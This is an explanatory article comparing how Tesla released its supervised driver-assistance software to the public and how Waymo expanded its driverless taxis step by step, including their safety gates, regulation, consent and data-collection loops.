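# Tesla's Public Beta and Waymo's Gated Rollout: Two Ways of Learning from Deployment

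## What Tesla and Waymo each released

Tesla, the electric car maker, sells its customers software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised). The software steers, brakes, changes lanes and turns at intersections while the owner watches the road from the driver's seat. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in a limited number of American cities. Both companies started with software that could not drive well and improved it by letting it drive on public roads and studying what went wrong.

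Tesla and Waymo released their systems in nearly opposite ways. Tesla gave unfinished software to a growing number of ordinary owners, almost everywhere at once, and relied on them to catch its mistakes. Waymo kept trained staff at the wheel until it judged the cars fit to drive alone in one area, and then moved on to the next. Anyone who has to release an autonomous system faces some version of this choice, and the two companies have now driven far enough that we can ask which release taught more about safety and how much harm each did. Most of the harm is crashes, some of them involving people who never agreed to take part. But holding a system back also does harm if the system would have prevented crashes in the meantime, so the slower release isn't automatically better.

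### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineers' association that writes standards for the car industry, sorts driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016. At Level 0, a human does all the driving, and the car provides at most warnings or momentary emergency braking. A Level 1 system controls either the steering or the speed, and a Level 2 system controls both, but the human is still the driver and must watch the road. At Level 3, the person may look away but must take over when the system prompts them to. A Level 4 system does all the driving within its limits, and if it meets something it can't handle, it must bring the car to a safe stop without human help. A Level 5 system would do all the driving without those limits, but nobody has built one.

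FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, or driver assistance. Waymo's is a Level 4 system, or driverless.

The levels record who has to watch the road, not how well the software drives, so a Level 2 system like Tesla's could in principle drive better than a Level 4 system like Waymo's. Tesla's *Article 39*, the dossier with which the company seeks exemptions from European rules, quotes the standard's statement that a level "expresses the design intention for the feature". This reading is faithful to the standard, though it also suits Tesla, which can advertise a very capable product while the owner stays responsible for it.

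The practical difference is that in a Tesla, the driver has to act, and is responsible, when the software misses a cyclist. A cabin camera and a steering sensor check that the driver is paying attention. If not, the warnings escalate, and if the driver ignores them all, the car slows to a stop. Waymo accepts legal responsibility for the driving and Tesla does not, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026).

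(Driverless doesn't mean that no human is involved. Waymo has remote staff who help a car that gets stuck, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted 161,824 such stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4.9 per thousand miles. But the car has no one in the driver's seat ready to brake in the last second before a crash.)

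The two systems also differ in their operating domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds and weather in which the maker allows the system to drive. The domain of FSD (Supervised) is very large. Tesla's product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, advertises driving "almost anywhere" under the owner's supervision. Waymo's domain is small, and smaller than it appears on the company's service maps. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone in August 2026, the cars did not yet take riders onto the city's freeways. Waymo planned to drive the freeways without public riders first, which it described as the final step before offering those routes. A domain can also shrink, as Waymo's did when it stopped using freeways for more than two months in the middle of 2026.

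A system's level of automation affects the domain in which a company can release it. A company with a human driver in every car can allow its software onto roads where it drives badly, because the driver can correct it. Without a driver, the company needs some reason to trust the software on each kind of road before the first ride.

### How the paths parted

Waymo once tried driver assistance itself. In autumn 2012, when it was still Google's self-driving car project, the team lent cars to other Google employees for the freeway part of their commutes. The volunteers drove onto the freeway themselves, settled into a lane and switched the system on. They had promised in writing to watch the road the whole time, and they knew a camera was filming them.

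Google described what happened in a public report three years later. The volunteers liked the system, and within weeks some of them had stopped watching the road. One was traveling at 65 miles an hour when he or she turned around to look in the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. John Krafcik, who then ran Waymo, said in 2017 that others had napped or put on makeup.

Google concluded that drivers supervise the software less well as it improves. When it makes fewer mistakes, they have less reason to watch the road and are less prepared when it eventually makes one. Google therefore dropped the highway assistant and set out to build a car that needs no driver.

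The trial is weak evidence because it was short, the volunteers were Google employees, and Google published anecdotes but no rates. It also doesn't establish how people behave in a car that warns them when they look away from the road, as a Tesla now does. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and Google believed in it enough to accept a long delay. Eight years passed between the trial and the first driverless service open to any member of the public.

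Tesla's release depended on human supervisors, whom Google had found inadequate. In October 2015 Tesla sent Autopilot, which kept a car in its lane and at a safe distance on highways, as a software update to cars that customers already owned. A year later it began to sell Full Self-Driving as an option, long before it had software that could handle a city. This approach is attractive because customers buy the cars, pay for the energy and supervise the software for free, and they use each update on a huge variety of roads within days.

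### Two release histories

In April 2017 Waymo began giving free rides to selected residents of the Phoenix area, its early riders, with a trained specialist at the wheel. By the end of that year it was running some cars in the suburb of Chandler with the driver's seat empty. It started a paid service in December 2018, mostly with specialists still on board. In October 2020 Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the general public in part of metropolitan Phoenix.

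That same month Tesla released FSD Beta, its first version for city streets, to a small group of owners. It admitted more owners over the next two years, and in late 2022 it opened the software to every buyer in the United States and Canada who asked for it. In 2024 Tesla replaced "Beta" in the product's name with "(Supervised)". The wider release increased the miles driven. Teslarati's *Tesla posts updated FSD safety stats as owners surpass 8 billion miles* (2026) gives about 6 million miles for 2021, 80 million for 2022 and 670 million for 2023, the first full year in which any North American buyer could have the software. It gives 2.25 billion for 2024 and 4.25 billion for 2025.

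Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD 'subscriptions' hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk's pay package wants* that Tesla stopped selling FSD for a single payment in February 2026, after charging as much as $15,000, and that new American customers now pay $99 a month. Tesla lists FSD as available in the United States, Canada, China, Mexico, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea, and its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) adds approvals in the Netherlands, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium.

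Waymo expanded slowly for years after Phoenix, then quickly. It opened to everyone in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, and in Austin and Atlanta through the Uber app in 2025. In Dallas and Houston, it began taking riders from an interest list in February 2026. It had carried nearly 150,000 people in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston before it opened to anyone with the app in both cities in August. In July, it was still preparing to drive employees without a specialist in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. By the start of September, it was gradually admitting the public in those cities from a list of tens of thousands who had signed up. The order of the steps has hardly changed since 2017. Waymo drives with a specialist at the wheel, then with the seat empty, and takes a few chosen riders before opening to everyone. The process took three and a half years in Phoenix but now takes months.

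After Waymo opened in three more cities, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put its total at 14 cities, while *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five places it already served: Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

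### How large each release is now

Tesla's owners passed 10 billion miles with FSD (Supervised) in May 2026, when they were adding about 29 million miles a day, twice the rate at the start of the year. A Tesla statement in Sina Auto's *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里。* (2026) gives a total of more than 27.5 billion kilometers, or about 17 billion miles, of "assisted driving" by November. The statement doesn't mention FSD by name, so the total may include more than FSD. The figure is still plausible, because going from 10 to 17 billion miles in six months takes around 38 million miles a day, and the number of customers rose over that period.

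That number was 1.74 million "active subscriptions" in the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.04 million a year before. Tesla counts everyone who ever paid up front, as long as the car is still active, because the definition comes from the pay package of its chief executive, Elon Musk. The count therefore includes owners who bought the software years ago and never switch it on. It excludes people on free trials, though the mileage total presumably includes their miles. Dividing the miles by the subscriptions gives about 20 miles a day per subscription.

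Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, according to a safety analysis that draws on the Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco metropolitan areas. It now adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, it would have reached about 320 million by the end of September. In California alone, it completed 1.53 million rides that month.

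Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet by city. Herger cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix, with a total of more than 3,600 across all the cities listed. At that fleet size, each car would drive around 150 miles a day. Waymo's small fleet therefore works all day, unlike Tesla's enormous fleet, which people use mostly for commuting.

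Tesla's fleet has driven about fifty times as far as Waymo's. At its April pace, it needed a little over nine days to match the distance Waymo had covered in its whole driverless history. Waymo's driving is concentrated in California, where its cars drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter, about two thirds of its total for the quarter if the Spanish figure is right. Of those California miles, 47.9% had no rider on board. Waymo can still learn from these trips because the cars encounter pedestrians and other traffic, but there is no passenger to hurt. Tesla's miles come from a dozen countries and every sort of road, all with a human supervising who may have prevented the failures one would like to know about.

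(Tesla has meanwhile started a robotaxi service of its own, which had reached 10 million miles by December 2026, though Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that it's unclear how many of them were unsupervised.)

### The feedback loop

Driving more miles makes a car safer only if failures on the road lead to better software. It helps to split this process into five steps. Suppose the software sometimes misclassifies a ladder lying across the lane as a road marking and drives over it.

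1. **Exposure.** A car running the software has to meet a ladder.
2. **Noticing.** The company has to find out that the car got it wrong. If the driver swerved in time there is no crash to report, only one more moment at which a human took the wheel, among a great many others.
3. **Finding the cause.** Perhaps the cameras never picked the ladder out, or perhaps they did and the software planned badly around it. These call for different repairs.
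4. **Fixing.** The company changes the software, or keeps the cars away from the situation until it can.
5. **Checking the fix.** The company has to show that the new version handles ladders, and that it hasn't got worse at something else. For a rare problem this means going back to the first step and waiting.

Tesla's advantage at the first step is very large. If ladders turn up once every 10 million miles, Tesla's fleet would have met about three a day at its April pace, while Waymo's would meet about five a quarter. This advantage could be decisive for rare dangers, and it is the best argument for Tesla's approach.

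The steps form a chain, so a company that is weak at one of them wastes some of its strength at the others. It learns nothing from a thousand ladders in the road if nobody notices them. Properly investigating five may be enough, unless a different kind of obstacle, which the fleet hasn't met yet, kills somebody.

Musk has sometimes talked as if the first step were the whole loop. In January 2026 he said that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly 10 billion miles of data, up from his earlier figure of 6 billion. When Tesla reached 10 billion, Electrek objected that mileage can't show when a system is ready to take full responsibility. That seems right, because mileage measures how often the software had the chance to fail in front of someone, and the value of those chances depends on the other four steps.

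## Deciding who may use the system and where

Each company controls exposure, the first step of the feedback loop, by deciding who may use its software and on which roads. Waymo bases these decisions mainly on its evaluation of the software. Tesla initially screened customers, but since November 2022 it has given access to almost any North American owner who pays for it. In Europe, where a regulator must approve the system before owners can use it, Tesla has had to gather evidence more like Waymo's.

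### Waymo's readiness review

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020), published in October 2020, describes how Waymo begins driving in a new place. Staff first drive the cars by hand, and then the software drives with a specialist on board. The driverless stage that follows starts small and grows only while the cars perform as expected. Waymo moved to this stage slowly. By then, its software had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, but only 74,000 of them without a specialist.

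Waymo does much of its testing away from traffic. It replays recorded drives in a simulator and uses a closed course to check that the simulator accurately models things like how the car behaves when it brakes hard.

Waymo holds a readiness review before it removes the specialist, releases new software, changes major hardware or significantly enlarges the operating domain. The standard is "absence of unreasonable risk", the car industry's usual definition of safety, which allows for the risk that always remains. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria Waymo uses to judge whether a release meets this standard.

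| Criterion | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have looked for hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and reduced those above a set risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm would follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement has passed its test, and how much risk the failures leave |
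| Collision avoidance testing | How well the software avoids crashes that other road users set in motion |
| Predicted collision risk | The expected crashes per million miles, at each level of severity |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops, crawls or gets stranded where it shouldn't |
| Rules of the road | How reliably the car obeys traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
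| High severity assessment | How the software performs where serious injury is likely, and how often new situations of that kind turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with every relevant bug, judging each by its worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Whether staff are resolving each risk above "very low" by its deadline |
| Field safety | Whether staff are watching for new dangers on the road and can suspend the service |

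Two of the criteria compare the software with human drivers. For collision avoidance, Waymo compares it with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the danger, which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. For predicted collision risk, Waymo adds simulated crashes, including ones that might have happened if a specialist hadn't taken over, to the real ones and compares the total with a human benchmark. It also compares each release with earlier ones to check whether it has got worse at anything.

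Each criterion has an owner, an expert who writes and presents a report on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, a group of executives, then approves the release or holds it back. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower a target quietly after the software has missed it.

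The board can also approve a release with limits. It can leave dense fog out of the domain, send the release to part of the fleet first, cap the miles the fleet may drive, or allot more of those miles to the cities Waymo knows best. The cap is especially useful when Waymo is unsure how risky a release is. Suppose the release will probably cause one serious crash every 10 million miles, but might cause one every million. If the fleet may drive only 100,000 miles with it, the chance of a serious crash is about one in ten even at the worse rate, and Waymo can study those miles before it raises the cap.

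An outsider can't tell how strict the review is, because Favarò and colleagues publish none of the targets. They also give no formula for combining the twelve results, which Waymo's leaders weigh by judgment. No criterion takes priority over the others, though a single event has sometimes been enough to block a deployment. Relying on judgment seems to be normal in the industry. In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, one participant described mileage targets for each phase of a release, while another stressed how hard it is to know when road testing is enough.

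Some judgment is unavoidable because nobody knows how to add the risk of a car being hacked to the risk of a car blocking an ambulance. But Waymo could publish its targets. It hasn't done so because it thinks industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure.

### Twenty-two months on the freeway

This procedure can be slow. Waymo's taxis still avoided freeways more than ten years after Google lent its employees cars for freeway driving. *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service* (Lee, 2025) describes a YouTuber's 2023 race between a Waymo and a Tesla across the Phoenix area. The Tesla took the interstate and arrived in about 26 minutes, while the Waymo took nearly 55.

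Freeways have few pedestrians and no complicated intersections, so they are fairly easy for an automated car to drive with a human supervisor. Driving them without a supervisor is much harder, because a car in trouble at 65 miles an hour may have nowhere safe to stop.

Waymo therefore repeated its stages for freeways. It rehearsed crashes, system failures and transitions between freeways and ordinary streets in simulation and on closed courses, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. By January 2024, its trucks and cars had driven millions of freeway miles with specialists at the wheel. That month it removed the specialists and let employees hail freeway rides in Phoenix (*From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing*, 2024). The rides were limited to employees and their guests and began outside rush hour, according to *Waymo testing driverless robotaxis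 on Phoenix's highways* (Crowe, 2024). Waymo extended freeway rides to employees in San Francisco in August 2024 and in Los Angeles in January 2025.

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in all three areas on November 12, 2025. It started with riders who had opted in to new features and gradually added others, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). The app routed a trip onto a freeway only if that made the trip meaningfully faster.

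In California, Waymo also needs state approval. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the operating domain, and the Public Utilities Commission reviews the passenger safety plan. The commission approved freeway driving in March 2024, so Waymo's own caution apparently kept paying riders off California's freeways for most of the next twenty months.

Waymo now expands to new cities faster because it can build on its earlier work. It compares the software's performance in the new city with a proven baseline and retrains the software where local features cause trouble, as it explains in *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025). A Waymo representative told the news syndicator ArcaMax that Austin, for example, has horizontal traffic lights. In Denver, the employees-only stage lasted about two months, compared with 22 months on the freeways. Waymo says it finds fewer local peculiarities with every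 city. If so, the shorter stages are reasonable, though they leave less time to find the peculiarities that remain.

### Tesla's Safety Score

A year after the first release of FSD Beta, only about 2,000 people had it, most of them employees or devoted owners, according to the car news site Carscoops. To expand beyond this group, Tesla needed a way to choose among people it did not know.

In September 2021 it put a button in the car with which owners could ask for access. An owner who pressed it agreed to let Tesla evaluate his or her driving, and the car began to compute a Safety Score from 0 to 100. Tesla's *Safety Score Beta* gives the original formula, which first predicts how often the owner will crash:

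Predicted crashes per million miles = 0.683 × 1.023^W × 1.127^B × 1.020^T × 1.001^F × 1.318^D

W is the number of forward collision warnings per 1,000 kilometers. B, T and F are percentages for hard braking, aggressive turning and following too closely. D is 1 if the car has shut off Autopilot because the driver ignored repeated warnings to pay attention, and 0 otherwise. The score is 115.4 minus 22.5 times the predicted crashes. A driver with no faults gets 100, and a single forced shutdown lowers the day's score to about 95.

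Screening drivers by score was sensible because unfinished software needs a careful supervisor, and a cautious driver seems more likely to be one. InsideEVs (2021) remarked that the score seemed to select drivers with enough self-control to drive as the system expected. Screening this way was also cheap, since the cars already had the sensors. Tesla could adjust the flow of new testers by moving the threshold.

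But the score measured the wrong skill, because four of its five factors described how the owner drove by hand. Tesla deliberately left out driving on Autopilot. Only the fifth factor, forced Autopilot shutdowns, concerned supervising the software, and an owner could avoid those by never switching Autopilot on. Tesla eventually also required 100 miles with Autopilot, but an owner could still earn a perfect score without ever having noticed and corrected a mistake by the car.

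The score could also encourage drivers to run yellow lights to avoid losing points for braking hard. Tesla later stopped counting hard braking when the car detects a yellow light, according to its *Previous Safety Score Versions*.

The threshold soon fell. In October 2021, owners needed a Safety Score of 100 out of 100 over 100 miles, which Elon Musk said about 1,000 drivers had achieved. By the end of that year, 60,000 cars had the software, according to HotCars. *Tesla Finally Lowers FSD Beta Safety Score Requirement* (Loveday, 2022) reported that the requirement appeared to be down to 91 in June 2022. By September, Tesla had extended access to 160,000 owners, and the last threshold it used was 80. By the original formula, a driver scoring 80 would crash 2.3 times as often as one scoring 100. Tesla expected most drivers to score at least 80, so this threshold excluded only the lowest-scoring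 drivers.

In November 2022, Tesla stopped requiring drivers to have a minimum safety score and 100 miles on Autopilot before they could use the Full Self-Driving beta. ArenaEV, an electric car site, quoted an owner who gained access with a score of 68 and promised to be safe.

### Access after the score

Since then the main condition has been payment, which Tesla has sometimes waived. In spring 2024 it turned the software on free for a month in nearly every car in the United States capable of running it. A trial like this is good marketing, but it also brings in drivers who, unlike paying customers, have shown no interest in the software, and who may know little about its faults.

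Tesla still restricts access, but it does so after drivers have started using the software. A driver who ignores three warnings loses the software for the rest of the trip. Tesla has also suspended owners, typically for about a week, after several of these lockouts. In one respect this is a better test than the Safety Score, because it is based on how people behave while supervising the software, as far as the car's sensors can detect.

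Tesla once required a good Safety Score from drivers who wanted its FSD software. It still uses the score for insurance and feedback, but now using the software can raise a driver's score. According to Tesla's *Safety Score*, version 3.0 counts every mile driven with FSD (Supervised) as a perfect 100 in the score on the app's main screen. A driver who scores 70 by hand but lets the software drive 80% of the miles gets a 94.

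Tesla also releases new software in stages. A version typically goes first to employees and a small share of the cars, then to more cars if nothing goes badly wrong. Version 10.2, for example, went first to owners with perfect safety scores. The stages can be very short. In September 2021 Musk announced that version 10.1 needed another 24 hours of testing and would come out the following night. Waymo would be unlikely to release a driverless system after one more day of tests, but Tesla can defend its speed on the grounds that a driver is supervising the car. Tesla hasn't published criteria that a version must meet before it goes to American owners.

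### Asking permission in Europe

American carmakers certify their own cars, and no federal agency had to approve FSD Beta in advance. In the European Union, a carmaker needs approval first, and the rules for driver assistance forbid some of what FSD (Supervised) does. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law lets a carmaker ask for an exemption for new technology if it shows that the technology is at least as safe as the rules require. One country's authority can then grant a provisional approval for its own territory, which other countries may accept, but approval for the whole union requires the European Commission's authorization. This helps explain why Tesla's approvals in 2026 came country by country.

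Tesla asks for five exemptions in its dossier. The first two would let the software start maneuvers by itself, on highways and on other roads, without asking the driver to hold the wheel, as long as a camera can watch the driver. The third would let it start a maneuver even if the driver has just received a warning about inattention. The fourth would let the car corner harder than the rules allow, and the fifth would let it exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic.

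The third request is the most surprising, since the driver's attention is the main safeguard. Tesla argues that the situation is rare. Only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America came within seven seconds of a warning, though that is still almost 13 million.

Tesla relies on its own engineers to test the software on European roads. They drove 793,000 miles in eight countries without a crash that Tesla attributes to the software. They also ran more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six cities, where each test was an encounter with a feature such as a crosswalk or a traffic light. The software passed over 99% of these tests. At roundabouts, it passed 98.9% of 6,974 tests and failed about 77, but Tesla says none of the failures were safety-critical.

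This is more than Tesla has shown for its American releases, but it is limited evidence about ordinary owners, because engineers are probably better supervisors than most customers. The distance is also short, so zero crashes in 793,000 miles is statistically compatible with a true rate of about one every 260,000 miles. Tesla's much larger crash comparison is based on driving by customers, mostly in North America, and Tesla admits that it can't adjust those figures for traffic density, weather or time of day.

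### How each gate can fail

Waymo gates its rollout by testing the system under stated conditions, so the results hold only for those conditions. Waymo learns little about driving on a wet evening in heavy traffic from an employee's ride through Phoenix outside rush hour. Employees may also know the car better than other passengers and report problems in more useful detail. Expanding in small steps limits the damage if Waymo has missed a hazard, but it also makes Waymo less likely to encounter that hazard. A fleet that drives 100,000 miles will probably never encounter a hazard that occurs once in a million miles.

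The freeway extension had this problem or a similar one. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026 because they kept entering active construction zones. Construction zones are common on freeways. Either 22 months of employee rides had not exposed the weakness, or Waymo knew of it and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Outsiders can't tell which without the targets.

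Commercial pressure can also weaken a gate that depends on one company's judgment. Waymo partly guards against this by having a separate team of safety experts, who didn't develop the methods, write the case that the process works. Another internal reviewer checks that case for bias, though all of these people work for Waymo.

Tesla's Safety Score measured how customers drove. It did not measure whether the software could handle a particular intersection. A perfect driver and a mediocre one got the same software on the same roads, and Tesla could only hope that the perfect driver would catch more of the software's mistakes.

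That leads to a second weakness. If the first thousand owners had few crashes, we couldn't tell whether the cause was good software or the screening of drivers. The software could then look ready for people who will supervise it less well. In the last quarter of 2021, the number of cars with the software grew thirtyfold and Tesla issued seven updates, so it would be hard to tell how much of any change in crash frequency was due to the new drivers and how much to the new code.

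Someone designing a similar release could avoid much of this confusion by admitting a random sample of ordinary users alongside the careful ones and giving both groups the same version for a while. The random group would be riskier per mile, but it could be very small, and it would give an early estimate of how the public will do.

### Who agrees to the risk

Tesla owners and Waymo riders both choose to use the systems, but the owners take on more. An owner who switches the software on agrees to supervise it and is legally responsible for the driving, but can also brake. A child in the back seat hasn't agreed to anything. Waymo riders consent by ordering the car, and the first freeway riders had asked for new features. Waymo's employees also chose to hail their rides, though it may be harder to turn down a new product when your employer makes it.

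Neither company asked the pedestrians, cyclists, construction workers and other drivers around its cars whether they agreed to the testing. A critic at autoevolution, a car news site, argued in 2021 that Tesla should test as other companies did, with engineers at the wheel and legal authorization. Engineers would have supervised the cars better, but the people around them would still have had no say. Requiring legal authorization would have come closer to giving them one.

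All driving puts people at risk without their consent. Nobody asks pedestrians before a teenager gets a driver's license, for example. We mostly accept this because a public authority sets the test and can take the license away. By that standard, what matters is whether someone who answers to the public approved the risk beforehand. State agencies did so for Waymo in California, and national authorities did so for Tesla in Europe, but nobody had to approve FSD Beta in the United States. Federal regulators could investigate and seek a recall afterwards. *Musk aims to roll out full self-driving to Tesla owners this month* (Hetzner, 2021) reported that Musk was planning the wider release in September 2021 while they were already pressing Tesla over its driver assistance.

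California leaves the regulation of driverless taxis to state agencies, so a city that objects can complain to those agencies but can't keep the cars out. When Waymo opened the Bay Area's freeways to riders, Dave Cortese, a state senator from Santa Clara County, complained that the company was expanding with "as little local control as possible", according to Briefly's *In U.S. first, pioneering Mountain View robotaxi company Waymo will take to Bay Area freeways*.

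## How each fleet turns driving into training data

Both companies now rely mainly on neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules that engineers wrote. To improve, a network needs examples of whatever it does badly. Most driving provides none, because software that can already handle an empty highway learns almost nothing from another hour of it. Tesla and Waymo have to find a few useful seconds in an enormous amount of ordinary driving, then work out what the car should have done.

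### How Tesla selects its clips

FSD (Supervised) runs on a single large network that takes in video from the car's cameras, the route and the speed, and outputs a steering command and an acceleration. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), told the computer vision conference ICCV in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* that thirty seconds of this input comes to roughly 2 billion tokens, the small pieces into which such a network divides its data. The network has to reduce these to two tokens, one for steering and one for acceleration.

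The network can easily learn the wrong lesson from its training clips. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) gives the example of a car that brakes because tree branches are shaking. If branches happened to be shaking in most of the clips in which a driver braked, the network can't separate the coincidence from the cause. It needs other clips in which drivers braked when the branches were still, or kept driving when they were shaking, so Tesla wants variety from its fleet as well as volume.

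Tesla's earlier software had separate parts for recognizing objects and planning a path, and it was easier to debug. Elluswamy argues that Tesla had to give up this design because nobody can write down what people want from a driver. For example, a car that meets a deep puddle on a two-way road may do best to swing into the oncoming lane if it can see that the lane is empty, but there's no good formula for how bad a puddle is. With the newer software, engineers can't fix a mistake by correcting a line of code. They mostly have to find better examples, so clips from the fleet are also Tesla's main way to fix mistakes.

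Elluswamy put the fleet's supply of video at 500 years of driving, far more than Tesla could ever store, so the cars save only selected clips. Some clips come from explicit triggers, which are recording rules such as "save the last few seconds if the driver brakes hard". Others come from small neural networks that each detect one kind of scene, such as animals in the road. The cars can also compare the driving network's predictions with what happened, and save the clip when the two differ.

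That comparison is the idea behind shadow mode, in which the driving software runs in the background while a person drives. Elluswamy described the comparison without using the term. If the driver slows down for a ball that rolls out between two parked cars, and the software would have kept going, the disagreement marks a moment worth saving. The software doesn't control the car, so its mistakes put nobody at risk. Shadow mode also lets Tesla collect examples from people who are driving by hand, so the fleet that supplies data can be much larger than the number of FSD customers.

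Shadow mode has two weaknesses. A disagreement between the software and the driver doesn't show which was right, since human drivers speed and roll through stop signs. The comparison also stops making sense soon after the disagreement begins. If the software would have changed lanes, the next second of video still shows a car that stayed in its lane. Shadow mode can therefore test many single decisions, but not a whole drive. Elluswamy similarly warned that a model can score extremely well on recorded driving and then drive badly.

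When FSD is driving, Tesla can learn from drivers' interventions. Elluswamy showed a clip in which the car passed too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, and the driver took over. An intervention like this is valuable because the software's own decisions led up to it and the driver then demonstrates a better response. But drivers also take over to park, to choose another route or because they are impatient, so Tesla has to separate corrections from other interventions.

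Hundreds of data labelers in a Tesla office in Utah do some of the sorting. They watch clips, mark good and bad driving, and report problems to engineers. Tesla then retrains the network. Tesla told European regulators that the network learns to imitate high-quality, safe human driving, so a clip of someone handling a strange situation well can go more or less directly into the training set. Elluswamy also described reinforcement learning, in which the software practices in a simulator and gets a better score for better driving.

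Before a release, Tesla tests the new version on a set of clips that it has balanced by hand, because a random sample would be mostly dull highway driving. It also reruns old failures. For the dog walker, Tesla ran newer software in a simulation of the scene and checked that it gave the pedestrian more room. If the new version does well, Tesla releases it to customers in stages, and their interventions start the process again.

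### What the labelers described

For an investigation published in May 2026, Reuters interviewed nine former labelers and a former Tesla self-driving engineer. The process they described broadly matches Elluswamy's account but sounds much less orderly.

One team in Palo Alto, California, dealt with near-misses of pedestrians, and one source said colleagues called it the "trauma team". Its members had special permission to see the footage, which engineers guarded closely, but some clips still reached other teams. Two of the former employees had seen drivers take over at the last second because FSD had failed to recognize people in crosswalks. Two others remembered clips from 2025 in which cars nearly hit children.

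Tesla collects near-misses and considers them important enough to have a team for them. A company that learned only from crashes would have to wait for many more people to get hurt. Most labelers, however, saw only the clips that managers assigned to them. There are decent reasons to restrict such footage, but a labeler who never sees the worst failures is less likely to recognize a mild failure of the same kind.

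Four former employees said managers often started new projects in response to news reports or social media posts. After a video showed light reflecting off a passenger's watch, blinding a camera and shutting FSD down, Tesla began work on sunlight obscuring the cameras. Another project, on railroad crossings, followed news stories about cars that had failed to stop at them.

Acting on public reports is reasonable, but it is odd that Tesla needed them when its great advantage is the data its own cars collect. Tesla may have known about some of these faults already, but if it had been setting priorities from the fleet's recordings, a journalist would seldom have been first to report a fault. Public attention also favors failures that look dramatic on video and happen to owners who film their drives, so it can miss less dramatic faults, such as regularly passing cyclists with too little room.

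By contrast, five employees said that speeding turned up regularly in the clips and that engineers and others above them gave it low priority. One labeler had seen a car doing 60 miles an hour in a 25 zone. Because people speed, a network that imitates them will learn to speed unless somebody marks those clips as wrong. Tesla seems to want some of this behavior, since it asked European regulators to let the car exceed the limit to keep up with traffic. Keeping up with traffic could explain a car doing 70 in a 65 zone, but it hardly explains 60 in a 25 zone.

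Two large screens in the Utah office displayed the miles FSD drove between interventions. One former employee said that in the period before Tesla launched its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025, the number would "go up and down like the stock market", with no consistent improvement. The number is a noisy measure, since it also changes when new customers join or people drive on different roads. But two labelers described the same pattern in the driving itself, saying each update improved some behaviors and made others worse.

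Elluswamy calls this the "whack-a-mole problem" and argues that a single large network avoids it, because Tesla can train it on all the known situations at once. He may be right, but by late 2025 he was saying that Tesla had used such a network for the last few years, so the updates that disappointed the labelers very probably came from one.

The Reuters account relies on nine people. Reuters didn't see the videos, and Tesla didn't answer its detailed questions. Seven of the labelers said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them, but they had spent their working days watching it fail, which may have made them more wary of it. Their testimony can't show how often FSD fails, but it is much better evidence of how the office worked, because they were there and several of them agreed on the main points. They also described low pay, monotonous work and constant turnover, which is a bad sign for labels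 that depend on consistent judgment.

### How Waymo reads its logs

Waymo automates more of this work. Its cars produce detailed logs of their drives, and a program called the Critic reviews them. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, the Critic checks the millions of miles the fleet drives each week for danger and broken traffic laws, as well as clumsy turns and uncomfortable braking. Engineers can then spend their time on the hardest cases.

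Riders and local communities also report problems, and they probably notice different things. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (George and Dolgov, 2024) that much of the feedback from riders was about where the car picked them up and dropped them off. A cyclist will notice a car passing too closely, which a rider looking at a phone may miss.

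When Waymo finds a problem, it pulls the relevant data from the logs, and automatic labelers categorize it. Labeling recorded data is easier than recognizing objects while driving, because the program can use what happened next. If a dark shape by the curb later stands up and walks away, the program can label it as a person in the earlier data too.

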